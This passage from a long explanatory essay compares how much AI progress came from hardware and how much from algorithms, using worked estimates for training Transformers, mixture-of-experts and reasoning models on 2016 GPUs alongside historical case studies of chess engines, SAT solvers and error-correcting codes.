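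Software delayed neural networks for a shorter time. Training on GPUs was possible but awkward from 2005 and reasonably convenient from 2007. Krizhevsky and colleagues still had to write their own fast convolution code, which they then released for free.

By the end of 2009, a determined student could have obtained nearly everything needed to build AlexNet, including ImageNet, CUDA, and a card with 1 GB of memory like the one Raina and colleagues used. Rectified units and dropout required only new ideas. A smaller AlexNet, or one spread over more cards, could therefore have appeared perhaps two or three years before AlexNet did. For most of the twenty years before that, a researcher who knew every trick would still have lacked the photographs and would have waited months or years for each training run.

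## Which AI methods in use today were out of reach ten years ago?

AlexNet took two graphics cards to train. OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Today's language models use four methods that nobody used on a large scale in 2016: training Transformers on web text, dividing a network into "experts", reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and long reasoning before an answer. Slow hardware was one reason, but one of the ideas also did not exist yet, and some of the methods depend on others.

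### Chips, links and money

In 2016 Nvidia's best card for machine learning was the P100. Ten years later the company was selling the GB300 in large numbers.

| | P100 | GB300 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 21 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 120-fold |
| Memory | 16 GB | 288 GB | 18-fold |
| Data read from memory per second | 0.73 TB | 8 TB | 11-fold |
| Data exchanged with other chips per second | 0.16 TB | 1.8 TB | 11-fold |
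| Chips joined by the fastest links | 8 | 72 | 9-fold |

Arithmetic became 120 times faster, but memory and links improved only about 12-fold. The gap matters more in generating text one word at a time than in training, where a chip fetches a weight once and uses it for many words.

Training budgets grew faster than memory or links. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run cost under $1 million a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions today. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that training Astra cost $500 million to $1 billion, assuming the run took 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. The final run is a small part of what a leading company spends on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in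 the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Transformers trained on the web

A *Transformer* predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. An n-gram table also does this, but a Transformer can use thousands of earlier tokens instead of a handful. The Transformer's central operation is *attention*. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by an earlier token's key gives a score for how relevant the earlier token is. The network then mixes the values of the earlier tokens, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

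Suppose the word "it" in "The cup fell off the table and it broke" has scores of 2 for "cup", 1 for "table" and 0 for "fell", ignoring the other words. Raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each result by their total, 11.11, gives a mixture of 67 per cent "cup", 24 per cent "table" and 9 per cent "fell". Backpropagation adjusts the weights that produce the lists until such mixtures lead to good predictions. A large model has dozens of attention layers, with layers of ordinary units between them.

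*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this design suits GPUs. Earlier language networks were recurrent, so they processed a text of 1,000 tokens in 1,000 consecutive steps. Attention handles all the tokens in a fixed number of steps, and a GPU can spread the work of each step over its many processors. But the network has to compare up to a million pairs of tokens, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. This overhead is large enough that older designs can be more efficient in small models.

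The hardware to develop the Transformer existed in 2016, but the idea was missing until Google researchers published it in 2017. Barnett's figure for the machine used in the published experiments, 85 trillion FLOP/s, matches eight P100 GPUs working with 32-bit numbers, which fitted in one server.

Training a Transformer on a large part of the web takes a great deal of computation. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training took 6 operations per weight for each token, which is about a trillion operations per token and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Google had already trained n-gram models on more text than this, so the obstacle was computation rather than a lack of text.

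### GPT-3 on the cards of 2016

If real training reaches 30 per cent of the P100's peak of 21 × 10¹² FLOP/s, one card performs 6.3 × 10¹² operations per second. At that speed, the 3.1 × 10²³ operations needed to train GPT-3 would have taken one card 4.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,600 years. Ten thousand cards would have needed two months.

Nvidia sold a server with eight P100s for $129,000, so 10,000 cards would have cost about $160 million. That was an extravagant sum for one machine learning experiment, but large companies and governments could have paid it. In 2017, Google's DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's estimate, nearly half of GPT-3's total.

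AlphaGo Zero was much easier to spread over many chips than GPT-3, because most of the work consisted of playing separate games with a fairly small network. Training GPT-3 takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and the running averages that the usual training method keeps. The total is 2.8 TB, which would fill 175 P100s. Fast links connected only eight P100s at a time, and techniques for splitting one network over hundreds of cards, such as ZeRO, came later. The P100 also ran at half speed with 32-bit numbers, the normal choice at the time. Training GPT-3 in two months was possible in theory, but a real attempt in 2016 could easily have taken half a year or failed.

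Training a 2026 model takes hundreds of times more computation. The largest run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra probably took a little more, since 100,000 chips with the GB300's 16-bit speed, running at 30 per cent of their peak for 90 to 120 days, would do 6 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. In a reply, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov says the strongest models may be exceptions and suggests 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

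| Training run | FLOP | Years on one P100 | P100s to finish in four months | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1,600 | 4,700 | $75 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 106,000 | 320,000 | $5 billion |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 500,000 | 1.5 million | $24 billion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 million | 7.5 million | $120 billion |

Training on the scale of Grok 4 was out of reach at any price in 2016, because nobody could have bought 7.5 million P100s. Nvidia's sales to data centres came to about $830 million in the year to January 2017, and the order would have been nearly 150 times as large. At 300 watts each, the cards alone would have drawn 2.3 gigawatts, while Epoch AI describes the largest AI data centres of 2026 as approaching one gigawatt. Data centres of that size take about two years to build, and Nvidia replaced the P100 with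 a much faster card within about a year. A government could have started building chip factories and power stations in 2016, but better chips than the P100 would have been available by the time they were ready.

Astra's 100,000 chips could repeat GPT-3's training in about 70 minutes, so a company can now try out many designs at a scale that would once have been its only run. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that number for one month at the largest site of December 2025, and expected it to more than double by the end of 2026.

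### Mixtures of experts

An ordinary network uses all its weights to process each token. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces some layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and a *router* that scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. Suppose a layer has eight experts with a billion weights each, and the router picks two. The layer can store what it has learned in eight billion weights, but processing each token takes only as much arithmetic as a layer with two billion.

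The name is misleading, because the experts specialise during training rather than being assigned subjects. If one expert does slightly better at first, the router sends it more tokens, so it gets more training and improves further while the others stay idle. To counter this, developers usually add a rule that spreads tokens more evenly.

Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, when there was little reason to save arithmetic by using only some of a model's weights at a time. LeCun's digit reader had worked well partly because it had so few weights. Mixtures of experts are useful when a model has so much to learn that it needs billions of weights, and when computers have the memory to hold them all. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, it would need the memory of 42 P100s or three GB300s. The system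 must also send every token to the chips that store its experts and bring the results back, in layer after layer, so slow links can cancel out the savings.

Mixtures of experts were already within reach in 2016. Sanderson and colleagues note that the method had proved useful in smaller models by 2017. By then, a Google group had also built a language network with up to 137 billion weights, using graphics cards older than the P100. Researchers later combined mixtures of experts with Transformers, found better ways to distribute the experts, and trained models on a scale large enough to make the extra engineering worthwhile.

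These models also need more text. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates that a model using 1/32 of its weights for each token should train on about 240 tokens per active weight, compared with the 20 usually recommended for an ordinary model. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, most of them unsuitable without filtering. Faster chips will not relieve this shortage, but it is not immediate, because text can be repeated up to five times with little harm.

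### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A model that has only learned to predict text imitates its sources, including their mistakes. *Reinforcement learning* instead trains it on the results of its own attempts. Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests.

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same problem.
2. A checker gives 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one.
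3. The training program subtracts the average mark. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive marks more likely and those with negative marks less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, the average and every adjusted mark are 0, so the model learns nothing from the computing time used.

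This makes the starting model very important. A model that solves a problem in 30 per cent of its attempts has a 99.7 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is 0.016 per cent. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and each model uses 37 billion weights, at 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one success takes the better model 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on average. It takes the worse one 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly twice as much as all the published experiments behind the Transformer.

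AlphaZero could start from random moves because one of two equally bad players usually wins, so even its first games included wins to learn from. A model that writes random words will almost never prove a theorem, so it has no successes to learn from. Developers can help a weak model by starting with easier problems or by first training it on worked solutions. A stronger model often writes these solutions today, but no such model existed in 2016.

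The reinforcement learning rule used to adjust the weights of reasoning models dates from the early 1990s, and DeepMind used a form of it for AlphaGo. But OpenAI did not release the first models trained this way to reason at length until September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* rates reasoning models as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

Evidence from large models shows how much this training can add. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares models by their *pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how well they predict text before any reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

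| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the tests. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. He also reports a concern that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI calculated the curve from only a small amount of text.

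All four models were already strong before reinforcement learning, so the table cannot show how weak models would have fared. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones, or did not learn a varied enough range of behaviour. The article calls this evidence suggestive but says there is "nothing conclusive". A small model may do badly because it has too few weights, has seen too little text, or is given problems that are too hard for it, and each explanation implies a different minimum amount of compute.

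A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, all of which affect the result. Its main benefit is probably that models get better at problems unlike those they practised on, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. There is also some evidence that it mostly brings out abilities the model already had, a possibility Nesov raises. If so, the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, as well as determining whether it can begin.

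This method was therefore probably out of reach in 2016, although nobody can say by how much. If it needs a starting model as large as GPT-4, the P100s would have cost $5 billion. If a much smaller model is enough, the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to build a good one.

### Long reasoning and many agents

Reinforcement learning teaches models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, trying approaches and checking them. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task at its highest setting, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so adding chips cannot produce the whole text at once, just as it cannot run all the steps of a single Markov chain at once.

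An *agent* is a model that acts as well as writes, for example by running programs and reading the results. Several agents can share a task. Infobae reports that in Astra, a lead agent proposes an approach and assigns others to test alternatives in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work when a task becomes too long to process at once.

Long texts take up a lot of memory because the chip stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. A model built like GPT-3 needs 4.7 MB per token. At 78,000 tokens, far more than the 2,048 the real GPT-3 could handle, that adds up to 368 GB, slightly more than the 350 GB for the weights. Six of the eight-card P100 servers could hold both. Each new token requires reading all of this data once, which takes about 20 milliseconds if every card reads at full speed. Ignoring delays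 in the links, generating 78,000 tokens would take less than half an hour. Someone with a trained model in 2016 could therefore have let it reason at length on about $800,000 worth of equipment.

Companies now run AI agents in very large numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at once inside Anthropic. Running agents depends more on memory and the links between chips than on peak arithmetic speed. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index that estimates how many agents a chip can serve when each has 262,000 tokens in memory. By that measure, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight of the company's earlier H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic. The world's capacity for running agents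 grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. In a test with one real model, however, the GB300 delivered only about half of what the index predicted.

With GPT-3's design, the keys and values of 30,000 agents at 78,000 tokens each would fill the memory of 690,000 P100s. Multi-query attention, a technique from 2019, cuts that to about 7,200 P100s by letting the 96 parallel attention units in each of GPT-3's layers share one set of keys and values, usually with a small loss of quality. The 10,000 P100s in the GPT-3 example could then have run all 30,000 agents at a few tokens a second each, finishing a long task in several hours. But GPT-3 would have made a poor agent, and the models that make good ones came from training runs that nobody could have done on P100s.

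## How much could earlier machines have done with today's methods?

The plan to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics cards from 2016 is only a calculation, but people have tested smaller programs. They run a modern program on an old computer, or on a new one slowed to the old one's speed, and sometimes they also run the old program on new hardware. Testing all four combinations of old and new programs and hardware shows how much each improvement helps alone and how much they help together.

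### Chess at the speed of a 1994 PC

Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 specialised chess chips to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) worked out how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a newer program, Stockfish 8 (2016), which has no neural network. To simulate slower computers, he limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine and rated it over 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older programs. He then used speed tests from old machines to match each limit to a year.

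At its 2019 speed, the chess program Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400 Elo. When slowed to 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. A 486 processor from 1994 runs 70 million, so a home computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had written the program. It would have searched far fewer positions than Deep Blue, which examined 200 million a second. Stockfish examines about 6,200 a second on a 75 MHz Pentium, which is faster than that 486.

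Stockfish's advantage over the best PC programs of each period was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The advantage was smaller on the slowest machines, which cannot do much with any program. Hippke estimates that his compute figures are off by perhaps 20 per cent, which hardly matters for a gap this large. He also gave Stockfish the same memory at every speed, more than a PC of 1994 would have had, but extra memory helps it only a little.

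Neural chess programs lose more playing strength on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, reaches about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish needs half as much compute to play equally well. Some larger networks would not run on such a PC. Training the network would also have taken more compute than anyone had in the 1990s.

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes the reverse test, running Rebel 6, a chess program from the 1990s, on a modern computer. Stockfish 13 won all 1,000 games, a result too one-sided to measure the gap between them. In a longer series of 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 941 Elo behind. That gives Rebel a rating of 2,689 on the new machine, compared with 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, a gain of 274 points from roughly 200 times as much compute. The gain could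 easily be off by 100 points, because it is based on only 18 draws and on ratings from lists compiled decades apart.

### Logic problems on a 1999 PC

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both old and new SAT solvers on both old and new computers. SAT, or satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "A or B, and not both B and C, and C if A" is true when A and C are true and B is false. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chip designs. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false, so a solver cannot try them all.

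A simple solver guesses a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and goes back when it meets a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, the leading solvers have also learned from contradictions. If making A true and D false always leads to a contradiction, the solver adds the rule "A is false or D is true" so it never tries that combination again.

Fichte and colleagues gave each solver 200 problems, with 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory per problem. The old machine was a Pentium III PC, and the new one was a server bought in 2019.

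| Solver | Solved on the 1999 PC | Solved on the 2019 server |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers on the old PC solved 94 problems and the old solvers on the new server solved 80. About two decades of better methods therefore helped slightly more than better hardware from the same period. The two teams tie at 124 if we count every problem solved by at least one of a team's three solvers.

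Results for individual solvers varied widely around the averages. The new server more than doubled siege's score but barely helped Grasp. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition for SAT solvers, yet on the old PC it did worse than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. If so, some of the apparent improvement in methods comes from a better fit to new machines.

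They also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. His simple backtracking solver, which doesn't learn, solved 6 problems on the old PC and 4 on the new server. With an extra step that simplifies each formula first, it solved 4 on the old PC and 45 on the server. The newer hardware and the extra step helped only when combined.

The experiment has acknowledged limits. It used one set of problems and left out many recent ones because the old PC could not hold them. It also excluded solvers that use several processors at once, so it misses part of the progress in hardware. The new solvers on the new server solved nearly all the problems, so harder ones might have shown a bigger advantage for that combination.

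### LeCun's digit reader with later methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the larger of LeCun's two 1989 networks for recognising digits and improved it with methods from the following 33 years. His laptop did the original three days of training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. A data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop, because the network was too small to use much of the GPU's capacity.

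The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from the later MNIST collection to the same size and used the same number of them. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, while LeCun's group had reported 102 mistakes. He then added the newer methods one after another:

| Network | Passes through the data | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 23 | 87 |
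| And a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| And images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| And dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

Someone who knew these methods in 1989 could have cut the errors by about 60 per cent. Training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three, but the finished network would have recognized digits just as quickly. Karpathy judged every change on the same test digits, so a little of the gain may be due to luck.

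More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291, the 1989 method made 54 mistakes, and using all the newer methods together reduced that to 24. But training with the old method went through the larger set 100 times, so it processed a digit 5 million times instead of 168,000. That would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation.

After these changes, Karpathy was running out of ideas that helped. A tiny Transformer of about the same size did worse than the old design, and several other well-known inventions matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make more progress. With today's methods, LeCun's group could have built a better digit reader, but they could not have built AlexNet.

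### GPT-2 for $73

The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 1.5 billion weights. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, puts the cost of training it at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for a week at $8 an hour each. His program, nanochat, trains a model that scores slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Training takes three hours on a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which rents for about $24 an hour. The total is $73, nearly 600 times less than in 2019.

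Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Programs that use the hardware better | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

The hardware factor comes from the usual growth in price-performance, since 1.3 to the seventh power is about 6.3. The other factors are guesses that account for the rest. Byrnes writes that he is not an expert on the subject and did not check the numbers in detail.

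*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* breaks down an earlier part of the fall in cost, from about $50,000 in 2019 to the $672 Karpathy needed in 2024. It attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware, 3 to better and less repetitive training text, and a little over 2 to better use of the chips. It also warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

The factor of 10 for hardware is probably too high. It relies on Nvidia's advertised peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which 16-bit calculations reach only if half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. In ordinary training the peak is about half that, which lowers the hardware factor to between 5 and 6. This lower factor is close to Byrnes's figure, but it means that the other causes must account for more of the saving.

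Nobody seems to have run nanochat on 2019 hardware, but the cost is easy to estimate. Training takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One TPU v3 unit has a peak of 420 trillion FLOP/s, and at 35 per cent of that it would finish in 76 hours, for about $600. The true cost might be higher, because nanochat's fastest attention code works only on the H100 and closely related chips. Even at twice the price, OpenAI would have saved 97 per cent of what it spent.

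OpenAI would also have needed nanochat's training text. Nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, whereas GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. FineWeb-Edu was built by using a large language model to identify educational pages, and no model of 2019 could have done that well. Educational text also suits the 22 tests, which measure knowledge and reasoning, so GPT-2 may still be better at predicting other kinds of writing. The choice of text affects training time, which fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours on the same type of server when nanochat switched to another collection in March 2026.

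The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible, using fixed text and fixed hardware (eight H100s). METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, values such contests because their records roughly show how much human effort each gain took. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* puts the total gain at roughly 30-fold, nearly all from needing fewer operations. That is more than the 12.5-fold that Byrnes allows for learning methods and better programs in nanochat. One reason may be that some of the contest's tricks work only for one size of model, and Karpathy found that several of them did not help nanochat.

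### Dividing the credit

Published estimates of hardware's share of the progress in computer chess range from 23 to 88 per cent. Grace put it at about half and called the data very noisy. The 88 per cent comes from Thompson and colleagues, who compared programs from 1957 to 2019. Hippke's test with Rebel gives 23 per cent, because new hardware accounted for 274 of the 1,215 rating points separating Rebel on the old Pentium from Stockfish 13 on a modern PC.

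Like their figure for Go, the 88 per cent is a correlation, and it attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better programs. In their data, ratings rise by 242 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, Rebel should have gained about 557 points from its 200-fold increase, but it gained half of that. Diminishing returns explain some of the shortfall, and much of the rest probably arises because the 242 Elo includes gains from better programs.

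The 23 per cent figure has a different problem, which is easiest to see in the SAT results. The average score rose by 138, from 53 with old solvers on the old PC to 191 with new solvers on the new server. If the hardware changes first, it adds 27 and the new solvers then add 111, so hardware accounts for 20 per cent of the gain. If the solvers change first, they add 41 and the new hardware then adds 97, so hardware accounts for 70 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but about half of the gain appears only when both hardware and solvers have changed, and arithmetic alone can't determine how to divide that half between them.

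Hardware's share of a cost saving depends on the order in which the improvements are counted. Suppose nanochat's saving consists of a factor of 6 from hardware and a factor of 100 from everything else. Starting from $43,000, cheaper hardware saves about $35,800 if it is counted first, or 83 per cent of the total saving. If it is counted last, it accounts for less than 1 per cent. Comparing the logarithms of the two factors gives hardware 28 per cent in either order, which is the fairest single figure when the factors multiply.

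Even logarithms can't cleanly separate the gains from hardware and methods when the value of a method depends on the machine. A widely quoted estimate is that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but much of that gain seems to exist only for very large models. Hardware's share of the improvement also changes with the period measured. Hippke found that hardware accounted for about half of the improvement in chess programs over ten years but only 22 per cent over 25, because each further doubling of compute adds less.

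This makes it hard to use surveys of several fields to work out what share of progress came from algorithms, though the surveys contain useful measurements. Grace looked at six areas and concluded that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. She usually estimated the gain from algorithms by subtracting a rough allowance for hardware from the total improvement, which assumes that the two gains add up. She also warned that people tend to report on problems where progress was fast. In competitions, which keep the hardware fixed and are less open to this bias, SAT solvers improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. Some planning and scheduling programs roughly doubled in speed every year, but they had attracted attention because they improved so quickly.

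Thompson and colleagues also studied weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Across these three fields, plus chess and Go, compute explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in results. Ten times as much compute was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate, and with protein models that scored 6.7 points higher on a scale of 100. At BP, it was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of successful wells, though that share also fell by 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. In each case, steady improvement took exponentially more compute, which users got by spending more as well as by waiting for cheaper chips.

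### Larger problems favour better algorithms

Fields chosen for study may not be typical. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took all 113 problems discussed in a set of 57 textbooks and searched more than 1,100 papers for faster solutions. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem. They then compared the yearly gains for 110 of the problems with the speed of processors from 1978 to 2017.

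| Size of the problem | Problems whose algorithms improved faster than hardware | Median gain from algorithms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

The gain from a better algorithm grows with the size of the problem, which is also why size decides the crossover point. To find the closest match to a given item, a simple program checks all n items, while the best algorithm needs about log₂ n steps. That is 15 times fewer steps with 100 items and nearly 4 million times fewer with 100 million. For the median algorithm, improvements in method overtake improvements in hardware only at about a trillion items.

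The averages also combine very different histories. Algorithms for nearly half of the problems improved little or not at all, while those for 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, usually because somebody replaced an exponential-time method with one whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of n. A faster computer could not have made up for that difference, because if the old method takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items.

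Counting growth rates ignores overhead. To check whether this mattered, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps for 65 per cent of the problems and found that overhead had hardly grown on average. Multiplying large tables of numbers is an exception, because the algorithms with the best growth rates have so much overhead that nobody uses them. The study covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. It leaves out Monte Carlo simulation, Go programs and neural networks, so we can infer little about most AI from its percentages.

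### Gallager's codes

In his 1960 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Robert Gallager described a kind of code for correcting transmission errors. Engineers mostly ignored it for the next 35 years, but Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use codes of this kind. The delay was due partly to slow computers and partly to rival methods and a lack of interest.

The sender adds extra bits to a message so that certain small groups of bits, called *checks*, each contain an even number of ones. The receiver starts with a probability for every bit and uses the checks to improve it. Suppose noise has made bit A unreadable, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Bit A shares one check with bits B and C, which are 1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. For the number of ones to be even, A must be 1 when exactly one of B and C is 1, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If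 a second check gives 0.82 in the same way, the combined probability that A is 1 is 93 per cent. The receiver does this for all the bits, then repeats the process with the improved probabilities.

Gallager's codes put each bit in only a few checks, so the decoding work grows in proportion to the length of the message, but it was still a lot of work in 1960. Decoding a block of 504 bits, half of them message, with each bit in three checks, takes about 300,000 operations if there are 20 rounds and each round uses ten operations per connection between a bit and a check. An IBM 7090, a mainframe that cost nearly $3 million, did roughly 100,000 operations a second. It would have decoded about 84 message bits a second, while modems of the 1960s sent 1,200 or more over a telephone line.

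Gallager could simulate short blocks, but his codes work best with long ones. The 7090 would have taken about a minute to simulate a block of 10,000 bits. To measure a failure rate of one block in a thousand, a researcher might want to simulate 10,000 blocks, which would have taken a week of continuous running. A 1995 workstation doing 10 million operations a second would have finished in under two hours.

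Other codes needed much less computing. Reed–Solomon codes, also from 1960, had algebraic decoding methods and a guarantee of how many errors they could correct. In 1966 David Forney showed how to combine two simpler codes into a powerful one. Gallager's decoder had no comparable guarantee for a finite block, because the probabilities travel in loops and the decoder eventually counts a bit's own evidence again as if it were new.

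By about 1980, however, a university department could buy a minicomputer roughly as fast as the 7090 and leave it running for a week. Michael Tanner published a general theory of such codes in 1981, but few people took it up. Interest returned only after 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, whose decoders also improve their estimates in repeated rounds. Turbo codes needed only about 17 per cent more signal power than the theoretical minimum, far less than most experts had thought practical.

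David MacKay and Radford Neal then rediscovered Gallager's codes and showed in simulations that they were nearly as good as turbo codes. A new idea, putting some bits in many more checks than others, improved the codes further. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues used a computer to optimise how many checks each bit was in, and designed a code that in theory comes within about 0.1 per cent of the minimum power if the blocks are long enough.

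Commercial use had to wait longer than research, because a phone must decode every block immediately on a cheap chip. By 2002 Andrew Blanksby and Chris Howland had built a chip that decoded a billion bits a second. Slow hardware is a good explanation for roughly the first 20 of the 35 years that research was delayed. After that, a determined student with a minicomputer could have found out how good the codes were, but hardly anyone tried.

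## Do the gains from new algorithms appear only at large scale?

The estimate that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on at least one of three standard collections of text. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is better) from its number of weights, its amount of training text and its publication date, which stands in for the quality of the methods.

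By this formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The figure of 22,000 comes from extending that trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. A halving time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

Nobody has observed a gain that large. Ho and colleagues point out that their own data contain no gain of even 10,000. When they followed two fixed levels of loss directly, the halving times were 12 and 17 months, which would make gains of 600 and 90 over nine years. Their formula is also imprecise, since the published version gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. At 22 months, the nine-year gain is only 30.

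The formula also assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given month has equally good methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

The calculation also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a tiny model as in a huge one. Of its assumptions, this one matters most for the history of hardware. Ho and colleagues warned that it was probably wrong, and another group has since tested it.

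### Taking improvements out of a small model

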